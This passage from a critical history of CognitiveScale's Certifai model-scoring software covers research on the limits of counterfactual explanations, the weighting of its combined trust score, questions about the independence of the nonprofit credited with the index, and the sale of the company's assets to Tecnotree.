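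*Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) tested whether counterfactuals respect cause and effect. For example, a person can't gain a doctorate without getting older. None of the methods compared, including CERTIFAI, obeyed such rules every time. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review of the field by Chou, Moreira and colleagues, attributed the problem to the lack of any causal theory behind methods of this kind. Certifai's users could lock a feature, which prevents impossible changes to that feature but doesn't make two features change together.

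### The difficulty of finding the nearest counterfactual

In the conference version, Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that their search might not find the best counterfactual, and argued that no practical method for arbitrary models could guarantee it. Later theory largely supports them. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results and adds new ones. Finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-complete for common neural networks, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case and most experts believe none exists. With yes-or-no inputs, even getting reliably close to the best answer is hard.

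These results describe the worst case, and Artelt and colleagues point out that an imperfect counterfactual can still be useful. That is true for a loan applicant, who needs a change that works, not necessarily the smallest one. It is less reassuring for a robustness score, because an attacker may find a counterfactual that the search missed. An exact answer is quick to compute for a single decision tree, so Sharma and colleagues could have used their three decision trees to measure how far the search typically overshot, but they reported no such check.

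Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, criticise CERTIFAI for considering only distance and ignoring other qualities, such as how few features change. They also describe how the nearest counterfactual can fail if an applicant overshoots it. For example, a bank tells an applicant that a salary of £50,000 would be enough, but the model still rejects the applicant after they find a job paying £55,000. Their algorithm checks whether a counterfactual still works when the applicant overshoots, and in their experiments this check substantially increased the share of valid counterfactuals. They compared their algorithm with another multi-goal algorithm but did not run CERTIFAI.

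### Combined scores

Doyle-Finch and Freitas also object to adding up several goals with weights, because people usually choose the weights more or less arbitrarily. They were writing about search algorithms, but the AI Trust Index has the same problem, and Nguyen and Do's experiments show how much it can matter. Their framework averages four scores into one "Responsibility Score". These are the results for three neural networks on a German credit dataset, with a last column that recalculates the average without sustainability, a measure of computing cost and carbon emissions:

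| Network | Explainability | Fairness | Robustness | Sustainability | Combined | Without sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Tabular ResNet | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Transformer | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The transformer is the fairest and most explainable of the three networks but has the lowest combined score, because it needs far more computing. If sustainability is left out of the score, it comes a close second. A bank worried about discrimination could reject the best network for its purpose if it looked only at the combined score. Nguyen and Do recommend using the separate scores instead.

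In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that no method of explaining a finished model from outside can certify that its reasoning is fair. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race. The model approves both but counts debt more heavily against one. Certifai's default fairness score would not detect this difference, because an approved applicant adds nothing to a group's burden.

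None of the experiments on CERTIFAI followed a model into use, so they can't show whether a higher AI Trust Index meant less harm.

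## Reception, independence and the sale of the company's assets

Companies that ran Certifai on their own models could have supplied the evidence missing from the experiments, but CognitiveScale named hardly any of them. At the launch, Saxena told AIwire that two customers were putting the software into use: Jackson National Life Insurance, then a US subsidiary of Britain's Prudential, and an unnamed "top five" global bank. CognitiveScale also said it had been developing Certifai in the field for more than two years, first with the Canadian government and later with banks, insurers and healthcare companies.

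The Jackson claim has the best support, because the launch announcement quotes the insurer's chief information officer, Dev Ganguly. He said Jackson was excited to be working with CognitiveScale so that its AI systems would have "the right governance and controls around explainability, bias and robustness". This confirms that the two companies were working together. But Ganguly was describing what Jackson hoped to get, and he didn't mention Certifai, the ATX or any model Jackson had scanned. AIwire printed the same quotation, so its article is not a second source.

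The claims about the bank and the Canadian work rest only on CognitiveScale's own statements. The bank is unnamed, so outsiders can't ask it about its experience. CognitiveScale didn't say which Canadian department it had worked with, on which models or with what result. AIwire called the Canadian work a development project, so the government may have helped develop the software without ever relying on a score.

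When CognitiveScale sold its assets in December 2022, it was advertising that its main platform, Cortex, had given personalised suggestions to more than 100 million customers. That figure does not indicate how many models Certifai scanned.

### Listings, awards and reviews

CognitiveScale's changelog records that an edition called Certifai Pro reached the Amazon and Microsoft cloud marketplaces in April 2020. In September, CognitiveScale (2020) announced a listing on Red Hat Marketplace, an online shop for business software. In November, CognitiveScale (2020) added Certifai to Google's marketplace and offered a free 30-day trial.

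Lars Herrmann, Red Hat's director of technology partnerships, said that tools like Certifai were "tested, certified and supported" on OpenShift, Red Hat's system for running the same software on different clouds. This testing checks whether a program installs and runs, not whether its scores are accurate. The marketplace listing wasn't entirely independent, since IBM operated the marketplace and had also invested in CognitiveScale.

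Neither of the two analysts who commented at the launch reported any tests of Certifai. Dave Schubmehl of the research firm IDC, quoted in CognitiveScale's announcement, said that society needs to trust AI and that detecting bias would become "a critical requirement". He was talking about the need for such products and didn't mention Certifai. Modjeska, at Info-Tech, called Certifai "a tremendous step forward", but she relied on the company's description of it. She wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether Certifai would live up to its name, and advised readers to join the trial and find out for themselves. She also warned them not to leave bias to software alone. Her note is the most useful of the early notices because she was open about how little anyone knew yet.

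In November 2019, CognitiveScale announced that Certifai had won the "Responsible AI and Ethics" prize at the Global Annual Achievement Awards for Artificial Intelligence, which gave out 51 awards that year. The company didn't name the judges or describe any testing. In the same announcement, it said it was "currently building" both the core technology and the product around it, so Certifai was unfinished when it won.

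The following February, CognitiveScale (2020) announced that Certifai was a finalist for an innovation award at South by Southwest, the Austin festival. The selection process is clearer for this award. A panel chose 65 finalists in 13 categories from hundreds of entries and graded them on creativity, form, function and overall experience. The judges were supposed to see the finalists' demonstrations in person before picking the winners, but the city cancelled the festival that March because of the pandemic. Of the four criteria, only function might have covered whether Certifai's scores were right, and a judge with hundreds of entries to assess could hardly have checked them.

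There are few published accounts from people who used Certifai. G2's *Cortex Certifai Reviews & Product Details* has five reviews, with an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. Three of the reviewers received an incentive. One of these, a medical student, was also a business partner or competitor of the seller, and G2 left his rating out of its scores. Another had seen a demonstration. The third, an AI researcher, had used Certifai in a project to detect rumours on social media and found it hard to set up. The other two reviewers received no incentive. One had only recently heard of the software and hoped to use it, while the other seems to have used it and wanted better support for deep learning. None of the five mentioned the trust score.

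### Who stood behind the index

Buyers of Certifai couldn't check its scores against results the way lenders can with credit scores, so it mattered more who vouched for the AI Trust Index. At the launch, CognitiveScale said that AI Global, a nonprofit, had developed the index with CognitiveScale, academia, industry groups and business.

CognitiveScale credited its index to AI Global, an organisation that it had co-founded and that its own chairman, Saxena, led. Less than three weeks earlier, when AI Global (2019) introduced a new executive director, it named Saxena as its chairman and the University of Texas, USAA and CognitiveScale as its founders. The other two founders also had ties to CognitiveScale. USAA had invested in it and planned to use its software, and Saxena taught at the university, although a university has much less at stake in a lecturer's company than an investor does.

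AI Global was open about its founders, but CognitiveScale's launch announcement didn't mention that the company had helped found the nonprofit or that Saxena held a position there. AIwire's article, which quotes Saxena at length, also omits both facts. Most readers would have taken AI Global for an independent standards group.

AI Global was planning a certification mark, the Responsible AI Check, which it described as independent and "based on an AI Trust Index". If this had been the index in Certifai, any company that wanted the mark would have had a reason to buy CognitiveScale's product, and Saxena would have stood to gain from a standard set by the nonprofit he chaired. There is no sign that this happened, but the shared name made it hard for customers to tell the nonprofit's work from the product.

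It is also doubtful that AI Global designed the score. AIwire mainly credited CognitiveScale, which it said had developed the index "with AI Global". Kottaram, CognitiveScale's chief architect, credited the two organisations only with identifying six kinds of business risk, and the company's award announcements of November 2019 and February 2020 describe the index without mentioning AI Global. The calculation relied on CognitiveScale's own search algorithm and on a function it kept secret. Most likely, the nonprofit helped list the qualities a trustworthy system should have, and CognitiveScale worked out how to calculate the score. If so, the launch announcement made the index look more independent than it was.

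### The nonprofit's case

AI Global could reasonably answer doubts about its independence by pointing to the background of its new director, Ashley Casovan. She had been Director of Data and Digital in the Canadian government, where she led the development of what AI Global called the first national government policy on AI. CognitiveScale named the same government as its first development partner, but neither CognitiveScale nor AI Global said that she had worked on that project.

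The nonprofit also announced six new advisers. Three worked for HSBC, PwC and NBCUniversal, none of which appears on CognitiveScale's lists of investors. The other three came from the University of Texas, the health insurer Anthem and Microsoft. CognitiveScale listed Anthem as an investor by November 2019, and Microsoft had invested through its venture fund.

In 2021 the nonprofit AI Global renamed itself the Responsible AI Institute and began testing its certification scheme. The group said that more than 200 experts in policy, law, auditing, data science and business had helped to build the scheme. They had spent over two years turning the OECD's AI principles into something an assessor could apply. The World Economic Forum and the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute gave guidance. CognitiveScale, Anthem, American Express, Deloitte, Ernst & Young and several universities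 took part in the pilot.

With so many contributors, it would have been difficult for one company to quietly add its own product to the standard. But advisers don't make the final decisions, and Saxena still chaired the Responsible AI Institute's board when its *What's in a Name?* described the institute as having "become an independent nonprofit" over the previous five years.

Outside assessors would have been a better safeguard. *Adopting Responsible AI in Practice* (2021), a set of slides from the RAI Institute, describes a plan to license the institute's materials to accredited auditors, who would have had their own accreditation to protect. Demand was uncertain, though. Of the 80 responses to the institute's survey, 22 came from organisations that wanted their products certified and 24 from organisations that wanted to become certification partners.

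### Two indexes with similar names

The institute called its assessment framework the Responsible AI Trust Index. It sounds like the AI Trust Index in Certifai, and the two overlap, but they measure different things:

| | AI Trust Index (ATX) | Responsible AI Trust Index |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | CognitiveScale | Responsible AI Institute |
| Dimensions | Performance, robustness, explainability, fairness | Accountability, bias and fairness, data quality, explainability and interpretability, robustness |
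| What it examines | A model's decisions on real and altered cases | Data, algorithms and the organisation's procedures |

The institute's slides show the framework applied to two systems. The first is used to screen for colon cancer at a medical laboratory. For accountability, the laboratory had trained staff before they used the system and begun monitoring it for harm, such as delays for a particular ethnic group. For fairness, it had added a way to challenge a diagnosis that might be wrong. A Certifai scan couldn't have detected any of this, because the model would return the same predictions whether or not anyone could challenge them.

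The second example, an insurer's system for sorting claims, is harder to assess with either index. The insurer had chosen to limit its tests for bias so that it could collect less private information. If it didn't record people's ethnic groups, for example, Certifai couldn't have compared them. The institute could at least record the decision and the reason for it, but an assessor who accepts the reason still doesn't know whether the system discriminates. The insurer also kept the system's workings private and promised to explain them if an auditor asked. Certifai could have helped here, because it needed only the model's outputs.

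The differences between the two indexes suggest that the nonprofit was independent of the company. If Saxena or CognitiveScale had been steering the framework towards the company's product, they probably wouldn't have included accountability, which Certifai couldn't measure. The slides list counterfactual analysis, for which CognitiveScale sold software, among the improvements at the medical laboratory, but this is weak evidence of the company's influence because many other tools offered it too. The 200 experts therefore give some authority to the institute's certification, but none to the ATX, which they did not design.

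### The sale to Tecnotree

Tecnotree, a Finnish company that sells billing and customer-management software to telecom operators, announced on December 9, 2022 that it planned to buy CognitiveScale's assets (Tecnotree, 2022), and it completed the purchase the next day. The purchase included all of CognitiveScale's intellectual property, including Certifai, Cortex, a third platform called Truststar and 108 granted patents.

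The price was low. Tecnotree reported in a stock exchange notice, *Inside information* (2022), that it paid $600,000 in cash and took over $5.4 million in debt, a total of $6 million. O'Halloran reported in 2017 that CognitiveScale had raised about $50 million. Its lenders had a claim on the patents and other intellectual property, so most of the purchase price went towards what it owed them, and the shareholders probably recovered very little. Even if the whole price is assigned to the patents, it comes to only about $56,000 per patent.

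Tecnotree expected the assets to bring in another $5 million of recurring revenue in 2023, almost as much as it had paid for them. A healthy software business with similar prospects would normally sell for several times that price. Tecnotree cautioned investors that this was a "limited-asset purchase" and that CognitiveScale's past results might be a poor guide to future revenue. All of this suggests that CognitiveScale was short of money. It doesn't show that Certifai in particular had failed, because CognitiveScale had other products and neither company published separate sales figures for Certifai.

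Trust played a small part in the public case for the deal. Tecnotree (2022) mentioned "trust and governance capabilities" but mostly promised that the technology would help telecom operators segment their customers, personalise offers and earn more from 5G networks. CognitiveScale's announcement had the same emphasis and did not mention Certifai. The company's chief executive, Bob Picciano, was pleased that Cortex would continue under Tecnotree.

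Tecnotree benefited from the purchase, at least at first. It reported €6.2 million of revenue from AI and machine learning in 2023, more than the €5 million it had forecast, but didn't say how much of this, if any, came from Certifai.

### Certifai under its new owner

Work on Certifai had been slowing well before the sale. The changelog has 13 dated entries for 2020, six for 2021 and three for 2022, one of which covers only documentation. Some of the later releases were large, so these counts overstate the decline. The last dated entry is from October 10, 2022, two months before the sale. A later, undated version added support for newer Apple computers, dropped Certifai Pro on every platform and ended downloads from the company's website, so anyone who wanted the software had to ask a CognitiveScale representative. As of April 2024, the changelog listed no later version.

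Cortex fared better. Tecnotree used the technology it had bought in a new product line, Sensa, which it presented as a way to give telecom customers more personal and "humanised" digital services. Tecnotree had already told shareholders in its 2022 annual report that the platform would put Sensa in a leading position. Cortex Fabric, a sister product of Certifai, became SENSA Fabric, and CognitiveScale's *Release Notes* (2023) record a substantial update in April 2023.

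Tecnotree then revived the Certifai name, reporting the launch of "Tecnotree Certifai" in its results for the first half of 2024 (Tecnotree, 2024). It said the product met the requirements of the EU's AI Act and would help European telecom operators whose systems the Act treats as high-risk. The Act came into force only that August, so there can't have been much experience of complying with it. Software that tests for bias may well help an operator comply, but the Act also has requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping, which no scan of a model can provide.

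Tecnotree seems to have stopped advertising the trust score. In November 2024, its *Strengthen Telco Products Through Sensa Humanized AI-Enabled Experiences* offered to detect and manage risks from bias, poor explainability and lack of robustness, three of the qualities that Certifai used to score, but did not mention Certifai or an index. Almost two years after the purchase, Tecnotree was still selling some form of the technology, but apparently as one feature of a telecom platform and no longer as a general test for any company's models.

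Red Hat Marketplace still listed Certifai under CognitiveScale's name in April 2024, 16 months after the company had sold the product. The listing must have ended by April 1, 2025, when IBM closed the marketplace.

Saxena moved on to Trustwise. The Responsible AI Institute also outlived CognitiveScale, and was still publishing news on its website in December 2025.
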